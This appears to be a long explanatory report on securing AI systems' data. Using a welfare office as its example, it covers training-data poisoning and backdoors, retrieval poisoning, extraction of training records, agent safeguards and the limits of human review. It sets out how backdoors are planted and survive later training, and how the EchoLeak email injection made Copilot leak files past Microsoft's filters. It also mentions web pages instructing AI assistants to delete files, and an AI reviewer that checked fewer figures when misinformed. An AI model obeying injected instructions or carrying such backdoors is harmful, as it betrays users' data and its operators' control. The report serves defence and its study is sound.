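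A cheaper way to corrupt some image collections is to buy expired web addresses. These collections consist only of links, so whoever buys an expired address in the list controls what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way would cost about $60. That share is about 40,000 of the collection's roughly 400 million images.

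Once planted text enters the training data, its effect must also survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Clean instruction training afterwards left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters, which suggests that larger models may retain less of it.

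Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model in three further stages on clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, and it was strongest in the largest model. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent read, it did so for 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

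Hu and colleagues arrived at the 92.7% by giving the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counting a success if any attempt contained the command. That is a fair measure of the danger from a widely used agent, which will meet the trigger many times, but it is not the chance of harm on a single occasion. They also planted a large number of documents, about 500,000. With only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the success rate fell to 1.4%, a result from a single training run. Those 2,500 documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens, not much more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. So a harmful action that has to survive later training seems considerably harder to plant than gibberish.

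The two teams' results on model size may be compatible. Instruction training constantly draws on a model's general opinions and may weaken a planted one, but it never presents the trigger, so it doesn't correct the model's response to it. Neither team tested this explanation or trained a model close to the size of today's leading models.

### When clean data makes poisoned data stronger

Fine-tuning sets are smaller than pretraining collections and usually private, so an attacker would need an insider, a dishonest contractor or a compromised supplier. An attacker who gains access again needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. *SilentCall*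 (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor meant to make the model secretly misuse software tools. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the run's random starting conditions, and the usual measure of training progress gave no warning.

In these experiments clean data failed to dilute the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found conditions under which it strengthens the poison. They told a model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German at all, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had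 written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time, and everyone else in English. (An earlier line of research had already established that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data to a copy of itself. The effect of the clean lists was new.)

The researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps and got no German, so extra training time does not explain the result. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without any clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

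The fraud detector illustrates their explanation. Suppose an insider supplies 500 old files, all marked as fraud and all from one postcode. A model trained only on these files cannot learn whether the fraud label goes with the postcode or with benefit claims in general. Adding thousands of honest files from other postcodes teaches the model that benefit claims in general do not indicate fraud, so it attaches the label to the postcode.

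Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76. Adding any amount of unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves the strength at 0.03.

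The effect also appeared without number lists or German. The researchers trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that had a white patch and were falsely labelled 7. It then misread 9.8% of patched digits other than 7 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, this rate rose to 60.5%. In a test more relevant to safety, they fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the model without fine-tuning. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate under that instruction was 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction barely changed.

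An obvious way for an organisation to check a supplier's data is to train a test model on the new batch alone and see whether it misbehaves. A batch could pass that test and still create a backdoor when the developer mixes it with the organisation's own clean data. It is not known how often this would happen with real data. Clarke and colleagues built their poisoned sets deliberately and tested them on the image classifier and two small language models. In one of the language models, large enough doses of poisoned data also created a backdoor without clean data.

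### Poisoned documents in a system's library

Many organisations connect a language model to a document store so that it can answer from current rules or case notes rather than from its training data. In this arrangement, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the store for the few texts most relevant to a question and passes them to the model. An attacker who can add documents to the store can change the answers without altering the model's training.

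In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted texts to make an AI system answer chosen questions falsely, for example by naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The system's search had to find a planted text, and the text had to lead the model to give the false answer. The researchers assumed that the attacker could neither read the store of texts that the system searches nor query the model. Planting five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the false answer for 97% of the questions in one dataset. The attack worked on several models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which are now old, so the 97% may not describe a current system.

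A large store offers little protection because the model receives only the texts retrieved for each question. If a system retrieves five texts, five planted ones can fill the whole list. The attack is weaker where the store holds many genuine texts on the question because, as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes, the planted texts must outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. A welfare office's assistant would be most vulnerable on obscure questions, such as how to treat income from a foreign pension, where the store may hold only one genuine document.

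### EchoLeak

A planted document can contain an instruction instead of a false fact, an attack called prompt injection. The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and files. The security company Aim Labs discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an outsider needed only to send an employee one email containing instructions worded as ordinary business text. The employee did not have to click on anything. If they later asked Copilot a question and it drew on that email, Copilot could include confidential material from the employee's files in its answer, in a form that made the employee's own software send it to the attacker. At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image.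 The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its rule that removed outside links and its restriction on which sites the software could contact.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, and the flaw became public on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation as of 14 June, but judged that an attacker could have automated the attack, according to the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025).

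In EchoLeak, a single email added to the data Copilot read led to the theft of other data, so a loss of integrity caused a loss of confidentiality. An ordinary permission check would not have caught this, because Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the files. A welfare office that lets an assistant read claimants' letters alongside its case files gives it the same combination of access.

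### Getting training records back out

A model can also leak data without any tampering. Training adjusts its parameters to make the training text more probable, and the model can end up able to reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times. An attacker who uses the right prompt may recover a name, an address or a paragraph from a private file. A weaker kind of leak reveals only that a certain person's record was in the training data, which would still be damaging if the model was trained on fraud investigations.

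In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text verbatim, some containing personal details. They confirmed each passage by finding it in a large collection of web text, so the count excludes any memorised text that was not in that collection. The figure comes from a 2023 model and is weak evidence of how much a current one would reveal. A thief who extracted case notes from a welfare office's model would have no such collection to check against, and might be unable to tell real claimants from invented ones.

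### Attacks outside the laboratory

In nearly all of this research, the experimenters acted as the attacker, chose the target and gave themselves the access they needed. Their results show that an attack can work under the stated conditions. A success rate of 97% is the chance that an attempt succeeds under those conditions, and does not measure how many people are attempting such attacks.

The best count of real attempts concerns prompt injection. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for hidden instructions in a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's researchers searched for known patterns, then used an AI model and human reviewers to remove false positives, according to SecurityWeek. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to improve a site's search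 ranking, some helpful guidance and a smaller number of malicious instructions. A few pages told the reader's AI assistant to delete every file on the machine. According to a passage from the report in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, this attack was unlikely to succeed, and most of the authors were individuals who seemed to be running "experiments or pranks".

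Deliberate poisoning of training data is much harder to count. None of the studies above documents a case outside the laboratory, but that is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A well-made backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and the poisoned medical models passed every standard test. The New York University team stressed that harm can also occur without an attacker, because the web is already full of false medical claims and even curated databases of medical research contain treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

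Google's search was similarly limited. It covered public, mostly static web pages and left out social media. It also could not cover private mailboxes, where an attack like EchoLeak would have arrived.

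## How to secure data from collection to operation

The broadest official advice on protecting an AI system's data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its ten practices are mostly ordinary computer security applied to datasets. The agencies give no success rates for these practices, so much of the evidence on how well they work has to come from attack experiments.

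No single measure covers everything. An office could encrypt every file it holds and still train its fraud detector on forged ones.

| Protects | Measure | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Source checks and provenance ledger | Data of unknown origin, unrecorded edits | A trusted source that is wrong |
| Integrity | Cryptographic hash | Changes made after someone computed the hash | An attacker who can replace the hash too |
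| Integrity | Digital signature | Altered data sent with a fresh hash | A stolen key, or data that was false when signed |
| Confidentiality | Access control by data class | People without permission | Misuse by people with permission |
| Confidentiality | Encryption | A stolen disk, a tapped connection | Anyone who logs in as a legitimate user |
| Confidentiality and integrity | Isolated computing | Other software on the same machine | Poisoned data that arrives by the normal route |
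| Confidentiality | Differential privacy | Working out from a model whether it learned from one person's record | Theft of the record itself |
| Confidentiality | Secure deletion | Recovery of files from a discarded disk | Copies elsewhere, including text a model has memorised |
| Accuracy over time | Drift monitoring | Unnoticed changes in live data | Small, targeted changes |

### Source checks and provenance ledgers

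The agencies' first practice is to take data from authoritative sources and record where it came from. For example, a welfare office would get earnings data from the tax office, not from an emailed spreadsheet. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries added advice on suppliers in March 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* recommends quarantining outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have checked it for malicious content.

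The European standards body ETSI has turned similar advice into requirements. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends recording at least the web address and the time of download. The reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. When someone reports a poisoned page, these records let a developer check whether the training set includes the page and whether it was downloaded before or after the attack.

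A provenance ledger adds every later change to the record. The NSA recommends an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but never alters old ones. One way to build it is to include in each entry a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. If someone changes March's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in April's, so they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the edit. An administrator who controls the only copy could do that, so the office should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside, such as its auditor.

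A correct record of origin does not make the data safe. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before the copy, when volunteers have no time to undo the damage. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that this technique, called frontrunning, could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The ledger would still correctly list Wikipedia as the source. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them, but the agencies concede that reviewers may miss a subtle edit.

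Data from the open web has no such reviewers. The agencies suggest trusting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web data not to use it. Most offices will instead buy a model that someone else trained on web data. In that case, the agencies recommend asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, though a developer could honestly certify this without having checked.

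### A signed dataset with one changed record

Suppose the welfare office sends a developer a file of 10,000 old cases to train the fraud detector. In case 4,817, investigators found no fraud. Before sending the file, the office's archivist runs it through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

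Say the hash begins with 7c1e. An intruder then changes "no fraud" to "fraud" in case 4,817. The developer hashes the file on arrival, gets a string that begins with b402, and knows this is not the file the archivist hashed. The mismatch does not show which case changed, who changed it, or whether the cause was an attack or a faulty transfer. To make the altered case easy to find, the archivist can hash every case separately, then hash those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole file. The developer can then follow the mismatches down 14 levels to the altered case without comparing all 10,000.

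If the hash travels with the file, an intruder who controls the connection can alter the case and send it with a new, matching hash. A digital signature prevents this. The archivist signs the hash with a private key, and the developer checks the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the archivist's private key. The NSA also wants each person who revises the data to sign the revision, and training to stop if the database fails its certificate check.

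Now suppose nobody tampered with the file, but in 2019 an investigator confused two claimants with the same surname and wrongly recorded fraud in case 4,817. The archivist hashes and signs the file, and every later check passes because the file has not changed since. The detector therefore learns from a false fraud label. The checks would also miss labels that an insider changed before signing. NCSC-NZ likewise warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication. Only a comparison with something outside the file, such as the claimant's own account, could expose the error. The ledger can then show which other cases the same investigator recorded.

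Hashes work well against what the NSA calls split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired web address and replaces its content. If a list of image links includes a hash for each image, the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match its hash. This also removes images that legitimate sites have only resized, so the collection shrinks over time.

Someone could also replace a finished model's file with a different one. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share. NCSC-NZ recommends file formats that hold only a model's parameters, because other formats can carry malicious code that runs when the user loads the model.

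### Keeping claimants' data private

Access control starts with sorting data into classes by sensitivity and deciding who may read or change each class. The NSA generally wants an AI system's output to have the same classification as its input. Even a fraud score of 91 on its own reveals that the city suspects someone, so a clerk who is not allowed to open the person's file should not see the score either. Access control does little to stop a clerk from lowering a friend's score if changing scores is part of the job. For that, the office needs to require a second person's approval or keep a log that somebody reads.

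Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. A thief who takes a disk or taps the connection to the tax office gets only scrambled text, but an intruder who logs in with a caseworker's password can see everything the caseworker can. Programs usually have to decrypt data before computing with it. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's processor, keeps the decrypted data hidden from other software on the machine while the program runs, but it does not detect whether the data was poisoned beforehand.

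None of these measures controls what a model reveals about its training records once it is in use. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result. In its basic form, a training process M satisfies

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible results. The smaller ε is, the less the finished model depends on whether that person was included. Suppose an attacker considers it a coin toss whether a certain claimant's file was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, and 73% sure if it is 1. At an ε of 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit at all.

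Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by capping how far any one record can adjust the model and adding random noise to the adjustments. More noise improves privacy but makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to fall most for small groups, because the noise hides their patterns first. A detector trained this way might, for example, make more mistakes about seasonal workers.

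NCSC-NZ lists differential privacy among the methods that reduce the harm from extraction attacks but do not prevent them. That description is fair for removing names from files and for differential privacy with a large ε, but a small ε gives a real guarantee. The guarantee also limits the effect of one poisoned record, though it weakens with each additional poisoned record and is worthless against 250 at an ε of 1.

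The NSA also lists federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Ten cities could each train the model on their own files and send only the model adjustments to a central server. An attacker who compromised one city's system could still send adjustments designed to corrupt the shared model.

Secure deletion matters most when a disk leaves the office. Ordinary deletion often removes only the file's entry in the disk's index, so the agencies recommend overwriting the data, erasing the disk's storage blocks, or destroying the key to an encrypted disk.

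### Removing poison before training

NCSC-NZ considers preventing data risks often more effective than detecting them. It also reports that attackers are already poisoning training data. It cites the 2025 joint guidance for this, but that guidance describes methods and costs rather than particular incidents.

Both sets of guidance recommend filtering the data before training, and the joint guidance specifically recommends software that flags unusual records. Such software can catch an income with two extra zeros but will probably miss a planted document that looks ordinary. In one of the few measured results, from the experiment by Graf and colleagues, standard quality filters removed 94.5% of the planted comments that reached them. The developers had designed those filters to remove poor text rather than poisoned data, and an attacker could respond by posting more comments.

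The agencies' weakest advice is to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. They limit this to cases with few poisoned samples, but even there, experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues mostly provide evidence against it. Further clean training did slowly weaken some backdoors. Still, an office that buys more data as a defence could waste its money or make the problem worse.

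Training several models on different parts of the data and comparing their answers looks more promising. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the developer divides the data at random among ten models, each model receives about 25. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed even with 100 documents. They did not test this defence, though, and an attacker could overcome it by planting 2,500. Each model would also learn from only a tenth of the data. NCSC-NZ accepts that the cost may make this approach impractical for lower-risk systems.

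### Measuring drift

Checks made before training do not cover next year's claims. In June, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. To detect drift, the NSA recommends comparing the statistical distribution of current data with that of the training data, but it does not prescribe a formula.

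A common choice, especially in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable such as income into bins and compares the expected share of cases in each bin, e, with the actual share, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose half the claimants in the training data earned less than €1,500 a month, and 70% of this month's claimants do.

| Monthly income | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
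|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,500 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| €1,500 or more | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.17 |

Every bin adds a positive amount, because a − e and the logarithm have the same sign. By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a major one. These thresholds do not adjust for sample size. With ten bins and only 50 claims a week, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. With 1,000 claims a week, the average is about 0.01.

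The index also misses changes in what the data means. If parliament raises the income limit for a benefit, claimants' incomes may look the same as before while the detector still applies the old limit. Only later results, such as investigators' findings, can reveal this, and they may take months to arrive.

### Drift or poisoning

The NSA suggests that a gradual change in the data is more likely to be drift and an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but drift can be abrupt too, as in the agencies' own example of a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres. An attacker can also make changes slowly, and a good backdoor barely affects the aggregate figures.

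The insider from the earlier example, who slips 500 files marked as fraud, all from one postcode, into the training data, may barely change the data as a whole. Suppose the honest data has 100,000 files, 1,000 of them from that postcode. The added files raise the postcode's share from 1% to about 1.5%, which gives a PSI of 0.002, far too small to notice. The change within the postcode is much larger. If 5% of its honest files were marked as fraud, the added files raise that share to 37%, and the PSI for the fraud label there is 0.76.

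An analyst would find the attack by checking every postcode, but would also have many more false alarms to investigate. Checking each of 15 variables weekly makes 780 checks a year, and if 1% of them raise a false alarm, somebody has to look into about eight a year. Repeating those checks for each of 400 postcodes would produce about 60 false alarms a week.

The provenance of changed records is a better guide to the cause of a change than its speed. When an alert arrives, the office can look up which source the records came from and who approved them, then compare a few with an independent source. If the tax office confirms the new incomes, the change is probably real, whether it was sudden or gradual. If 500 files came from one employee's account on one evening, the office should stop using them while it investigates. ETSI recommends watching for both sudden and gradual changes in a system's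 behaviour, which means the office does not have to decide in advance what an attack looks like.

The joint guidance sets no threshold at which an alert must reach a person. It recommends continuous monitoring in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, so that staff can correct drift before it affects patients. A sensible rule would depend on how often the alert is false and what the system does until someone reviews it. A failed signature should go to a person at once, because signatures almost never fail by chance and training can wait. A PSI of 0.15 for rents can go into a monthly review.

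If the number of scores above 80 doubles overnight, someone with the power to hold the letters should see the alert before any go out. If investigations open automatically after two days, a data team that works Monday to Friday will see a Friday evening alert too late.

### Extra safeguards for AI agents

An agent can act on bad data as well as repeat it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A welfare office following this advice would not let an agent suspend payments. Its more detailed measures are for organisations that use agents for riskier tasks anyway, or whose low-risk agents could end up performing them.

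Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that summarises a letter needs access to that letter, not to the whole archive or the payment system. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done and a new permission check for each request, because an agent that checks only at start-up may act on a permission the office has since withdrawn.

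An AI agent can in effect lend its privileges to someone who lacks them. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this danger with an imaginary agent that installs software updates and can change any file on a company's computers. An insider outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. They propose supplementing access control, which governs what data an agent can reach, with "action control", which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do at the moment it acts.

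Least privilege limits the damage from a prompt injection but does not prevent one. A language model receives the office's instructions and the claimant's letter as a single stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to prioritize the office's instructions, which is known as an instruction hierarchy. But this training only teaches the model a preference, so a cleverly worded letter may still override those instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes filters and other input controls as a partial remedy, and EchoLeak bypassed Microsoft's filter.

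Splitting the work between two agents gives a firmer separation. The agencies suggest distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the welfare office, the reader could open letters but use no other tools, and would pass on only fixed fields such as a date and an amount. The actuator could update records but never see the letters. An instruction hidden in a letter might still make the reader report a false income, but it could not reach the actuator and make it email the file to a stranger.

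The last barrier controls what may leave the system. Software can block messages that contain case numbers or bank details, and restrict the agent to a list of approved destinations. Such a list fails if an approved site forwards data elsewhere, and EchoLeak got past this kind of restriction. The agencies therefore want a person to approve steps with serious or irreversible consequences, such as network transfers and the deletion of critical records. They insist that the system's designers or operators decide which steps need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker's text could cause it to classify sending out a file as routine.

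More detailed US guidance is being prepared. In October 2026, NIST was still developing *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt a general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including predictive systems and agents. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the US government's new official term for AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them.

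### Logs, ledgers and the duty to delete

Security staff want to keep records, but data protection law requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions. The Australian Signals Directorate wants monitoring of agents to cover prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and decisions. Under such monitoring, an agent that reads claimants' letters would copy much of their contents into its log, where more people might see them. The agencies also acknowledge that very large logs make it harder to find the entries that matter.

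An office can reduce the conflict by logging a reference to each letter and its hash instead of the text. An investigator with permission can then open the original and confirm that it is the version the agent processed. But if someone has since altered or deleted the letter, the hash shows only that the original is gone. A claimant who appeals needs to know what text the system used, so the office should keep a copy with restricted access at least until the appeal deadline passes.

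Entries in an append-only ledger cannot be deleted, but people can in some circumstances demand that an organisation erase their data. The NSA recommends these ledgers "where feasible" and accepts that organisations may need to delete old material, but does not explain how to reconcile the two. The usual solution is to keep personal data outside the ledger and store only its hash there. If the organisation later deletes the data, the hash remains and the rest of the ledger can still be verified.

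However, a plain hash can reveal the data it was made from. A nine-digit identity number has at most a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and look for a match. The office can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it, and destroying that string along with the record. Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data depends on whether anyone could reasonably link it to the claimant.

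Deleting the record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The office can still use the ledger to identify which versions of the model used the record, and leave it out of the next one. Deletion can also destroy evidence. If the office erases a batch of old cases and later suspects that an insider poisoned them, the remaining hashes can prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but cannot restore the cases if no copy exists.

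## Why human oversight can fail: theory and arithmetic

A detector trained on genuine, up-to-date records will still misjudge some people, and the law relies on an overseer to catch those mistakes. Since the 1980s, theorists have argued that automation itself makes people worse at this job. Simple arithmetic also shows that even fairly careful reviewers can introduce more errors than they remove.

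### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

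Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after long enough without practice will overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet the operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

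The operator may also not know what state the plant is in. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since it is unclear how the operator could judge those decisions.

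Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. This spending would reduce the savings for an employer who automated to spend less on skilled staff.

The loss of knowledge applies to a welfare office too, though not all of the other problems do, because a caseworker can usually read the file before she decides. Someone who assessed claims by hand for ten years knows what a seasonal worker's income normally looks like. A colleague who joined after the office adopted the detector has mostly seen claims with a score attached, and may seldom learn whether she judged them correctly.

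Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success, and training then favours confident, simplified summaries that a tired person will approve. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while a long plan is running. Some of their evidence of declining skills comes from self-reports and early studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

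### When review adds errors

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 1% of them are wrong. Reviewers check every decision and correct 60% of the errors, but they also overturn 2% of the correct decisions.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| System errors that remain | 100 | 40 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 198 |
| Total wrong decisions | 100 | 238 |

Review more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, even though the reviewers catch most of the system's errors and leave 98% of its correct decisions alone. The system makes 99 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of wrongful overrides creates more errors than the reviewers correct. Of the 258 decisions they override each day, 60 were wrong and 198 were correct.

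To find the break-even point, let p be the system's error rate, s the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review removes errors from a share s·p of all decisions and adds them to a share f·(1 − p). The two are equal when

f = s·p/(1 − p)

With p at 1% and s at 60%, f is about 0.6%, or 60 wrongful overrides a day. Even reviewers who caught every error could overturn only about 1% of the correct decisions before they introduced as many errors as they fixed.

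The next table keeps the same reviewers and changes only the system.

| System's error rate | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review | Break-even rate of wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 580 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 390 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 238 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 204 | 0.06% |

These reviewers help only while the system is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. A software update that lowers the error rate below this level could therefore make their review harmful, even if the reviewers did not change. In practice, they would probably override the system less often as it improved, so they would do less harm but also catch fewer errors.

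The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Review would still be worthwhile in the original example if each error it corrected would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as each error it introduced. A hospital might reasonably judge a missed tumour to be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the cost of the review itself. Review lowers the expected loss only if

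q < 1 − r − c/L

where q is the probability that the system's output is correct, r the error rate after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. In the example, r is 2.38% and the system's own error rate is 1%, so review would not pay even if it were free. If better reviewers brought r down to 0.5% and each check cost €2, review would pay only where an error costs more than €400.

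### 500 staff hours a day

Reviewing 10,000 cases a day at three minutes each takes 500 staff hours, or about 71 people each working seven hours without a break. Ten such reviewers could give each case 25 seconds.

Reviewers find more errors when they have more time, but with diminishing returns. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which reviewers find the same fraction of the remaining errors in each extra minute. If they catch 60% of errors in three minutes, they catch 84% in six, and daily review time rises to 1,000 hours. Total wrong decisions fall only from 238 to 214, because the 198 wrongful overrides remain. Extra time would reduce those only if it also made reviewers better at recognising correct decisions.

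Lijo's model also predicts that people who trust a system too much will work faster and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Results from an AI reviewer are weak evidence about people, but in this test, measuring only speed would have favored the misinformed reviewer.

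Reviewing fewer, well-chosen cases is usually better. Suppose the office could select 1,000 cases containing 80 of the 100 errors. The same reviewers would miss 32 of those errors and wrongly overturn 18 correct decisions. With the 20 errors in the unreviewed cases, the total would be 70, and the review would take 50 hours. According to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), this works only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the selected cases. In the paper's environmental case study, the reviewer's predicted break-even accuracy was 93.05%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%.

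For human review, an office would typically select the cases the system is least certain about. This misses errors the system makes with high confidence, as it may when someone has forged a record or planted a backdoor.

### Whether there is time to step in

A human on the loop has to stop something that is already happening. Oversight of this kind can work only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

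Suppose an AI agent wrongly suspends a claimant's benefit at 4 p.m., two hours before the weekly payment run closes. The caseworker checks her alerts once an hour. She then needs 30 minutes to understand the case and 45 minutes to get her supervisor's approval, and the payment system takes 10 minutes to register the change. In the worst case this adds up to 145 minutes, 25 more than she has. The claimant misses the payment and can't pay the rent, although nobody in the office has been especially slow. Making every suspension wait until the following week's run would give the caseworker seven more days, while hurrying her would save a few minutes.

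Bainbridge drew similar limits for industrial plants. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

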